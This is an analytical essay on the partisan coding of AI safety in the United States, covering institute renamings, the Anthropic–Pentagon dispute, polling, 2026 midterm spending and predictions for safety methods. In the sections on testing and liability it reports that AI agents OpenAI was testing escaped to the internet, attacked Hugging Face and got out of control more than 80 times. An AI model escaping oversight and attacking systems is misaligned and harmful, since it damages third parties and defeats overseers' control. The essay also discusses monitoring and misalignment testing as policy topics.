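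President Biden linked AI safety to a party in power. In October 2023 he signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, and the Commerce Department then set up the US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Reporters made the association too. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) calls the institute a "Biden-era" body in its opening.

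Lutnick's explanation was openly political. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But the statement also gave CAISI much of the institute's old work, including reaching voluntary agreements with AI companies and testing their models for abilities useful in cyberattacks or in making biological and chemical weapons. CAISI would also oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

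Observers disagreed about what the new name meant. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift away from reducing long-term risks and towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, argued that the core mission had continued because both parties supported it. Lutnick's language supports Carvao's view, while the list of tasks supports MacKenzie's. Lutnick may have dropped the word "safety" because it sounded Democratic, but this is an inference based mainly on his remark about censorship.

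Britain had made a similar change four months earlier, under a Labour government. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It promised that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work would not change. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better described work on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. A ministerial statement published the same day by Parallel Parliament (2025) still warned of risks from "the models themselves".

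Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the government appeared to be moving away from safety. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, so some people suspected that British ministers wanted to please Trump, though none of these documents confirms that. Both governments kept testing for the dangers that security officials worry about, and the British government explicitly left out the subject most likely to annoy American conservatives.

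### "Woke AI"

Trump attacked that subject directly in July 2025. His executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells federal agencies to buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only if they are truthful and ideologically neutral. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios (2025).

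The order's requirements are milder than its language. It applies only to federal purchases, allows exceptions for national security, and lets a company show neutrality by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions it gives a model. It doesn't mention catastrophic risks or testing for dangerous abilities. Its target is closer to the work of AI ethics researchers, many of whom dislike the safety field.

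AI safety could still suffer if people confuse it with efforts to reduce bias. Companies use much the same training methods to stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon as they use to shape how it talks about race, so a politician can describe both as censorship. People do seem to distinguish between the two when asked about each separately. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025), a survey of 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans, found the strongest support in both countries for accuracy and safety, and more cautious support for reducing bias. The survey did not test what happens when a party leader treats safety and bias reduction as the same thing.

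### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a more safety-focused company, and several of its founders and early investors had ties to effective altruism. It nevertheless sold its model, Claude, to the American military, under contracts that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products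 within 180 days.

Officials used the dispute to tie Anthropic to the left and to effective altruism. In a post on 27 February, Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" (reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Department of War*). Trump wrote of "Leftwing nut jobs at Anthropic" (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'*). The Pentagon's top research and technology official called Amodei a liar with "a God-complex" (Council on Foreign Relations, *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*). Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, quickly took the other side, describing Anthropic's two limits as "commonsense policies" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*, 2026).

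These insults don't prove that ideology caused the designation. The Pentagon might have objected to any supplier that limited lawful uses of its product. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) also describes the dispute as being over two exceptions and says the company supports all other lawful national security uses.

The courts have not finally settled the dispute. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. The majority found "ample support" for the security concern. Republican presidents had appointed all three judges, including Karen Henderson, who dissented.

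On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicted with a California federal court's ruling on a parallel designation (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

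### Divisions within both parties

Republicans remained divided over AI despite Trump's hostility to Anthropic. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes three camps. The sceptics, who are mostly religious or populist, include Senator Josh Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. They worry about jobs, children and the power of large technology companies, and many of them welcomed the Pope's recent encyclical on the dangers of AI. The techno-optimists, such as the investors David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, want to build AI as fast as possible and beat China. They are the smallest camp but the most influential in the White House. Most elected Republicans belong to a third group, which generally favours business and knows little about AI.

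Democrats were no more united than Republicans. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and imprison violators for up to 20 years. Other Democrats asked for a select committee or federal safety reviews. Among Republicans, Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk", while House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium. Senate Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.

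Basu nevertheless called the division between Trump and the Democrats "staggering" and thought federal regulation almost unimaginable before 2029. That description fits the president better than Congress. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used votes and public statements to rate every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic). The two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They were far apart only on data centres, which house the computers that run AI, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. These ratings may overstate how many Republicans would vote for safety rules that Trump opposed, because public statements commit members to little.

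### What voters think

The partisan gap among voters is much smaller on AI than on climate change. The table also includes local elected officials and, for comparison, the 2018 climate question.

| Who answered, and when | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Adults, October 2026 | AI needs more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
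| Adults, October 2026 | More anxious than hopeful about AI | 46% | 34% | 12 points |
| Local officials, 2022 | Government should regulate AI | 75% | 43% | 32 points |
| Local officials, 2023 | Government should regulate AI | 84% | 68% | 16 points |
| Adults, 2018 | Humans cause climate change | 89% | 35% | 54 points |

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults that produced the September figures. About eight in ten people wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, with similar shares in both parties. Democrats and Republicans differed more over whether to prioritise the environment or competition with other countries. So they agree on a central aim of AI safety and disagree more when AI policy involves older political disputes.

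The October figures are from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator polls on behalf of progressives, who have an interest in showing that regulation is popular with everyone. But AP-NORC, which has no such alignment, also found that most Republicans were uneasy. More surprisingly, Navigator found that only 56% of independents wanted more regulation, a smaller share than in either party. If people were mainly choosing sides, independents should fall between Democrats and Republicans.

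Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 local officials in 2022 and another 500 in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. The gap between Democrats and Republicans in support for AI regulation halved between the two surveys, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar, because Republican support rose faster. The parties differed less about AI's likely effects than about what government should do. A general Republican dislike of regulation would explain that even if AI itself had not been ideologically coded. Both surveys took place before Trump returned to office, so they can't show how local officials responded to his position on AI.

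For *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) asked 11 Americans a day whether they supported further development of AI, collecting 8,551 answers between April 2024 and May 2026. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30. Republicans became more supportive than Democrats in December 2024, a month after Trump's election. Jones suggests that people may trust a powerful technology more when their own party is in charge. If so, some of the 22-point gap over the speed of AI reflects opinions of Trump, and the gap should shrink under a Democratic president. The respondents were paid volunteers on a survey website, though, and opposing AI development is not the same as supporting safety measures.

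Small partisan gaps can also grow quickly. The gap on Covid-19 vaccines was about as small in May 2020 as the gap on AI regulation was in 2026, and the vaccine gap roughly doubled in a year and a half.

### Evidence from other countries

Surveys show little sign of a left-right divide in most of the other countries studied. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Participants compared hypothetical AI rules in pairs and chose one rule from each pair. The rules differed in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether government or companies would be in charge, and whether they were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a rule that favoured safety than one that favoured innovation. This preference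 was statistically significant in every country except China.

Whether people placed themselves on the left or the right made no difference to the kind of regulation they wanted. How risky they thought AI was mattered much more. But that analysis combined all seven countries, so it could have hidden a divide among the 2,012 Americans. The rules also had no party labels, and Cohen's welfare experiments suggest that such labels can matter a great deal.

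Britain's Conservative government created the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Labour kept it under a new name. The American institute also survived a change of party, but the new administration criticised its institute's past much more harshly than Labour did.

### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

AI groups first spent heavily on a general election for Congress in November 2026. They worked mainly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million from super PACs focused on AI, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted more regulation. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a larger figure, $250 million, because it includes cryptocurrency groups.

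| Network | Aim | Main sources of money | Results in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One light federal law in place of state laws | Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife | Won safe seats and one in Florida, lost its three chosen competitive races |
| Public First | Binding rules for leading AI companies, with support from both parties | Anthropic and some of its staff | Its four best-known Democrats won, and four of its five best-known Republicans lost |
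| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Less political power for the AI industry | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future's largest bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements calling Graham "Data Center Darline" and won.

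Supporters of regulation claimed a victory in an election where Democrats did well almost everywhere. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats took both chambers and at least seven Republican Senate seats, and Gage reports that they gained more than 40 House seats. Nine of the ten candidates whom Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed were Republicans. If the wave alone gave each of those nine a 90% chance of losing, and the races were independent, all nine would lose 39% of the time without any AI money. Races in a wave tend to move together, so the real chance would be higher.

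Public First's results are more informative because it backed candidates of both parties. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, although the network wanted much the same rules from all of them. In one Florida district, it supported a Republican, Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat supported by Leading the Future. Party seems to have mattered more than AI policy in these races. The wave can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, but that is only one race.

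Newsweek reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were enthusiastic about AI. That means little without the share among Republicans who kept their seats, which could have been almost as high. Labels such as "pro-AI" are also unreliable. Gage describes Alliance for a Better Future as a pro-AI group and says it spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers, a Republican who lost in Michigan. Yet Rogers had said in September that "we must slow down development", and an adviser to the group told The American Conservative that AI was "already inflicting clear harms".

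Survey results differ on how much voters cared about AI. In an exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But when a New York Times and Siena poll let people name their most important issue, fewer than 0.5% chose AI or data centres (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). Both results can be true, because a person can call many issues major. The Center for AI Safety, which favours regulation, acknowledged that AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*).

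Votes on data centres themselves were much easier to interpret. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. In a Gallup survey that May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, which is too many to come from one party. But these voters were mostly worried about electricity bills and water, and some may never have thought about whether people will be able to control AI.

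### Voters, politicians and activists

Voters have barely coded AI safety as left or right. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. People can't easily take their opinion on AI from a party if they trust neither party on it. AI also rarely decides how people vote, so many have had little reason to find out where the parties stand.

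National politicians have coded some parts of the subject much more than others. They are clearly divided over data centres, which Trump has warned online "the Radical Left" would lose to China. Anthropic has become a partisan target, though much of the hostility comes from Trump and his officials. Testing for catastrophic risks still has sponsors in both parties. Democrats could yet turn it into a party cause, but Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect them to divide, because very different kinds of Democrats won in November.

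Coding is strongest among activists and donors, but it follows factions more than parties. Effective altruists, AI ethics researchers and religious conservatives all want restraints on AI companies, though many of them distrust one another. Some activists are trying to create a clearer party divide. Gage reports that Guardrails Alliance and its allies want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI industry, whereas Public First wants both parties to take up the issue. If Democrats bring AI bills to recorded votes in the new Congress, voters will get much clearer party cues than they have had.

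## What the cases predict for AI safety methods

In 2025 Congress cut support for wind farms but kept it for nuclear plants. If the parties divide over AI safety, some of its methods will probably also lose much more support than others, and the seven cases give some idea of which. The predictions below run to the end of 2028, shortly before Trump's term ends, and each comes with an observation that would show it to be wrong.

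### Laws in force and laws proposed

Three states, all with Democratic governors, have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Congress has so far only debated such rules.

| Measure | Main duties or powers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers publish a report on each new model and tell the state about catastrophic risks | In force since January 2026 |
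| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers register and publish safety plans, and all report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Takes effect in 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Developers write risk plans, undergo independent audits and report incidents | Sent to House committees in July 2026 |
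| Senate draft (federal) | Developers owe the public a duty of care, and the government can block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September 2026 |

The law firm O'Melveny explains that California's large developers must also report the risks of models they use only internally, and that each violation can cost them up to $1 million. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

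New York's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must register and publish a safety plan. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York opened registration on 10 November, and a week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

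Not all conservatives have treated these as Democratic laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point".

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would place heavier duties on larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It competes with dozens of other AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in January.

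Republicans have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from the budget bill. Republican lawmakers tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They then left the measure out of the annual defence bill, and the Senate leader, John Thune, called it "controversial" (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Six months later states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, 2026).

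Proposals with Democratic support now also include an override of state laws. A House draft from June 2026 would have suspended state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Its two lead sponsors narrowed the override in the FRONTIER Act, which helped win over AVERI, a group that promotes AI audits, according to Capitol Releases. The Senate draft would also override state laws (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)). Congress had passed none of these by the end of November. The privacy group EPIC argues that a president or agency cannot erase state laws without Congress (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)).

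### Testing by outside evaluators

Capability tests check whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into computers. Misalignment tests check whether it deceives people or evades their control. Officials in both parties support capability testing, which resembles ordinary security work. The federal testing centre, CAISI, and its British counterpart both continued this testing after a change of government. Misalignment testing is more closely associated with safety researchers and nonprofit evaluators such as METR.

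American health agencies added the hepatitis B vaccine to school requirements with little public attention, and AI capability testing has also started quietly. The federal government will therefore probably still be testing AI models for weapons and hacking abilities at the end of 2028. If officials cut any tests, they will probably cut misalignment tests first. Both predictions would be wrong if the government stopped testing for weapons abilities but kept testing for deception.

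A recent incident may weaken the distinction. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The incident was both a failure of control and a cyberattack, so security officials now have their own reason to want misalignment tests.

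### Incident reports and published safety plans

State officials and safety groups were the first to press for these disclosures, but some companies now support them. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would write recent state laws into national law, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026).

Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food is a close parallel. Food companies did not want a different label in every state, and Congress replaced Vermont's law with a federal one less than a month after it took effect. AI companies have the same reason to want a single standard. By the end of 2028, Congress will probably pass one that replaces at least part of the state AI laws, with votes from at least a quarter of the Republicans in each chamber.

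A court could end these disclosures for reasons unrelated to ideological coding. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that an appeals ruling could undermine transparency laws across the country. Sokhansanj writes that the company objects to revealing trade secrets and to compelled speech, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries.

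New York exempts AI incident reports from its public records law. The exemption may keep individual incidents from becoming partisan disputes, since obscure measures did well in the earlier cases, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the reporting law works.

### Training a model towards written values

Some companies write down the values they want a model to have, then train it to follow them. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution. In the original version of its method, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the written principles. An AI judge then compares pairs of answers, and further training favours the ones that fit the principles better. OpenAI publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. These practices have spread because companies chose to adopt them, not because of legislation.

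Critics already describe Anthropic's constitution in political terms. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called it a corporate plot to "impose on Americans their corporate laws" (Fortune, 2026). He later said that policy preferences "baked into the model through its constitution" would pollute the military's supply chain (Gizmodo, *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*). He also feared that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military (Fortune, 2026).

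Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* extends the complaint to most of the field. It calls Anthropic's safeguards a system of political censorship and dismisses the danger of runaway AI as largely a distraction. Its most specific evidence is a trick question about whether a chatbot would misgender a celebrity to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. A foolish answer might reveal political bias, but it wouldn't show that training a model to refuse to help with weapons is a pretext for censorship.

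The complaint could still spread to such training, because a single document can serve very different purposes. It might include instructions to be even-handed about abortion, to refuse help with nerve gas, and to let people switch the model off. An official who orders a company to strip "its values" from a model may remove all three.

Hostility to the Covid-19 vaccines spread to mRNA work on influenza, but news of the dispute over the HPV vaccine did not turn people against other vaccines. Value training looks more like the mRNA case than the HPV case, because its political and non-political uses share a method, a name and often a document.

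By the end of 2028, at least one federal rule or major contract will probably restrict value training broadly enough to cover behaviour with no political content, such as accepting shutdown. If every restriction covers only political subjects, the ideological coding has not spread to non-political behaviour in this way.

A label experiment could test the idea sooner. Researchers would tell a large sample of people that a model refuses to help make nerve gas. They would attribute the refusal to "Anthropic's constitution" for half the sample and to "security settings" for the other half. If the label changes Republican and Democratic support for the refusal by the same amount, there is no sign of a coding effect.

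The Pentagon dispute is weaker evidence, because a military buyer has reason to resist any supplier's limits. Nossel argues in *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* that Anthropic had in effect already accepted a second Claude that would do almost anything the Pentagon asked. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, Özden (2026) thinks even the government version could sometimes refuse, and argues that free-speech law could protect Anthropic's choice of values. That argument might help in court, but it would probably worsen the political problem, because it treats a model's values as the company's own expression, which is roughly what Michael complains about.

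Publishing the values could also protect a company. Under Trump's order against "woke AI," disclosure is one way to show neutrality, and critics can check a public document for bias more easily than private training data.

### Interpretability and monitoring

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations to find out why it behaves as it does. Most work at AI companies and universities, and few people outside the field have heard of their research. Companies use it in some checks of new models, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended investing in it. The closest historical match is the work of engineers who found ways to clean electronics without CFCs, which gave neither party much to oppose.

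Interpretability should therefore remain largely uncoded. A 2028 poll that describes it neutrally should find a partisan gap of less than 10 points, and a larger gap would refute the prediction. The main risk is that politicians start using interpretability to search rival companies' models for political bias.

Monitoring systems watch what AI agents do, and either stop them or alert a person when something looks wrong. People associate monitoring more with computer security than with any political party. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. Security companies also sell monitoring to ordinary businesses. CrowdStrike, one of the largest, was buying two AI monitoring and testing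 firms in late 2026.

A business that monitors its AI agents is the first to benefit, just as someone who buys an efficient light bulb saves on electricity. Businesses of similar size in the same industry should therefore adopt monitoring at about the same rate in Republican and Democratic states. A difference of more than 10 percentage points would count against this prediction. Monitoring is more likely to become ideologically coded if companies use the same systems to watch what their customers say, because it would then look like surveillance or censorship.

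### Liability and licensing

Liability rules make developers pay for harm their models cause. Attorneys general from both parties are already suing OpenAI. California's Rob Bonta, a Democrat, sued in November 2026 under state laws on public nuisance and unfair competition. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the July attack days later, from Hugging Face, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Florida's James Uthmeier, a Republican, had sued in June over the way OpenAI released and marketed ChatGPT. He alleges negligence and fraud, among other claims, and seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to National Law Review (2026).

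The cities that sued gun makers in the 1990s used legal theories similar to those in the AI lawsuits, and in 2005 a Republican Congress shielded gun makers from most such claims. The AI lawsuits have broader political support. Attorneys general of both parties will probably file new suits against AI developers in 2027 and 2028. This prediction is wrong if attorneys general from only one party file them.

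A licensing system would require developers to get government permission before releasing a model. Safety advocates and some senators support versions of this, and the Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models. But whichever party held the presidency would control that power. Since the Pentagon excluded Claude, Democrats have had a new reason to worry about how Trump's officials would use that control. Many Republicans also dislike new regulators.

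Under President Trump, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved quickly to rewrite long-standing radiation rules, so a licensing agency might not stay neutral for long. Congress will therefore probably not pass a law before 2029 that lets an agency block AI models. The absence of such a law would be only weak evidence for this reasoning, since industry lobbying could have the same result.

### Limits on computing power and a pause

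More computing power usually makes stronger models possible, so capping it or pausing training would slow development across the industry. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar are the best-known supporters of a ban on superintelligence. A ban also has supporters on the right, including Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, who signed a 2025 statement calling for one. California and New York do not cap computing power and use it only to decide which developers their laws cover.

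The closest case to a binding cap or pause on AI is the 2009 carbon trading bill, which would also have put a costly limit on a powerful industry. Almost no House Republicans supported it. Unless there is a disaster first, at least 90% of Republicans will probably oppose any binding AI cap or pause that reaches a recorded vote. This prediction would be clearly wrong if a third of them voted for one.

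Trump would probably resist as well. Garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, thinks it will be extremely hard to persuade Trump to do anything he expects to hurt the stock market. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterm elections, according to Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. But this prediction could quickly fail after a severe AI accident, just as Angela Merkel reversed her nuclear policy after Fukushima.

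American voters may not object to an agreement just because it is international. In a survey experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, Americans had no clear preference between national and international AI rules, while Chinese participants preferred national ones.

### Chip exports and location checks

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips abroad, especially to China. Biden introduced the main controls in 2022, and Trump later loosened some of them. By November 2026 the Commerce Department was moving to add new restrictions, according to Johnson. Politicians in both parties who worry about China support such controls.

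Smugglers can get around export rules, so some legislators want chips to have built-in location verification. In May 2025, Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require it for exported chips. A House version had sponsors from both parties.

One way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the round trip takes time *t* and light travels at speed *c*, the chip's distance *d* from the server must satisfy:

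*d* ≤ *ct*/2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Beijing. A slow reply proves little, because the network may have been busy.

Location checks don't restrict what an owner can do with a chip. But engineers have also proposed chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence, and owners may see location checks as the first step towards such chips. In August 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, publicly rejected "kill switches" after Chinese officials questioned it about possible backdoors.

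New Jersey's handgun law shows how a law can make this fear much worse, because it gave opponents a good reason to stop the first sale. If Congress passed a similar law for AI chips, every chip sold in the United States would need a remote lock once one manufacturer had shipped a reliable one. Rival manufacturers and large chip buyers would then have a strong reason to prevent that first shipment, even if they thought the lock worked well and had no political objection to it. They could also object, as with sterile seed, that the lock would give its maker power over customers.

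A few large companies buy most AI chips, and they would resist by lobbying rather than by threatening shopkeepers, as opponents of smart guns did. Foreign buyers might switch to Chinese chips.

Bills that only require location checks on exported chips will probably keep sponsors from both parties through 2028. Bills that also allow remote shutdown, or that cover chips used inside the United States, will probably lose most of their Republican support. If Republicans support both kinds equally, the comparison with handguns is wrong. Legislators can reduce the risk of losing Republican support by stating that voluntary use of a lock will never trigger a requirement. New Jersey did something close to this when it repealed its handgun mandate.

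### Data centre restrictions

Local governments can refuse permission for data centres or limit the power and water they use. The ballot measures of November 2026 showed that neighbours of all political views support such limits, but the parties in Congress already disagree more about data centres than about any other AI subject.

Opposition to West German reactors also began in the conservative countryside, before the Greens took it into parliament. Opposition to data centres may follow the same path, with local limits continuing to pass in Republican areas while almost all the votes for a national moratorium come from Democrats. This prediction is wrong if, by 2028, voters in Republican counties usually reject local limits, or if a quarter of Republicans in Congress support a national moratorium.

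Local limits are a weak safety method. Companies can build elsewhere, and a limit on water use does not make a model easier to control.

### The dispute over campaign strategy

Many advocates want to keep AI safety out of party politics. They advise researchers to avoid public arguments about unrelated causes and to let specialists write standards before politicians take sides. They point out that climate campaigners also appealed to universal values, but fossil fuel companies still helped make climate change partisan.

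The hepatitis B requirements and the later CFC deadlines suggest that this quiet approach can work. But a field has limited control over its reputation. Merck's lobbying turned the HPV vaccine into a legislative fight, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has drawn hostile attention to AI safety. The quiet approach best suits testing standards and incident reports, and would do little for a pause, because no agency could impose one without the public noticing.

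Others want to make a conservative case for AI safety. *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024), by the technology company AE Studio, reports that fewer than 2% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed called themselves conservative. The company told Republican lawmakers that research on controlling AI would help the United States beat China, and found many of them receptive. It recommends using advocates who really are conservative. Its evidence comes mostly from its own private meetings, and it acknowledges that it was seeking government funding for the kind of research it does.

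The Kigali Amendment is the best historical support for this strategy, because business groups helped it win many Republican votes. The failed replication of a study on patriotic environmental appeals suggests that conservative language alone may not be enough. Presenting safety as a way to beat China may also lead the people it persuades to oppose any pause or agreement with China.

Garrison argues that advocates worry too much about polarisation, because partisan support helps a cause that is already popular. In this account, criticism from Democrats made Trump retreat on tariffs because voters disliked the tariffs. Some right-wing users praised Sanders for opposing Flock's surveillance cameras while insulting him in the same posts. Support from partisans with large audiences could put similar pressure on Trump over AI. Garrison also wants more money for right-wing groups that worry about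 AI, so this strategy is compatible with building support among conservatives.

The Covid-19 vaccines contradict the general claim that popularity protects a cause, since majorities of both parties at first wanted a vaccine. The tariff example is also an imperfect match, because a president may find it easier to drop an unpopular policy than to adopt one his opponents have championed.

Garrison's argument is stronger for the states, where Democratic governors signed all three frontier AI laws. It is weaker for Congress before 2029, because a federal law would need Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto. Earlier calculations favoured the one-party route for urgent dangers, but only if one party can pass a law. A partisan campaign could still produce hearings and more state laws.

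The historical cases suggest that the best strategy depends on the method. A partisan campaign could hurt advocates of testing and incident reports the most, because both parties already support those methods. A pause has less cross-party support in Congress to lose, and its advocates may gain more from public attention.

### Where the analogies fail

Millions of people decided for themselves whether to have a Covid-19 vaccine, but a few companies make most of the technical choices about leading AI models. If one of them trains its model to refuse to help with weapons, the safeguard applies to all its users, whatever their politics. Ideological coding would therefore affect adoption mainly through officials, investors, staff and large customers. Its effects are harder to predict because one executive can keep or remove a safeguard for every user.

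AI companies also have commercial reasons to adopt safeguards, since an agent that attacks another business can lead to lawsuits and drive customers away. DuPont had a commercial interest in safer chemicals too, but it expected to sell the substitutes at much higher prices, while an AI company may earn nothing extra from a misalignment test that delays a release. Commercial interest can also work against safeguards. California accuses OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

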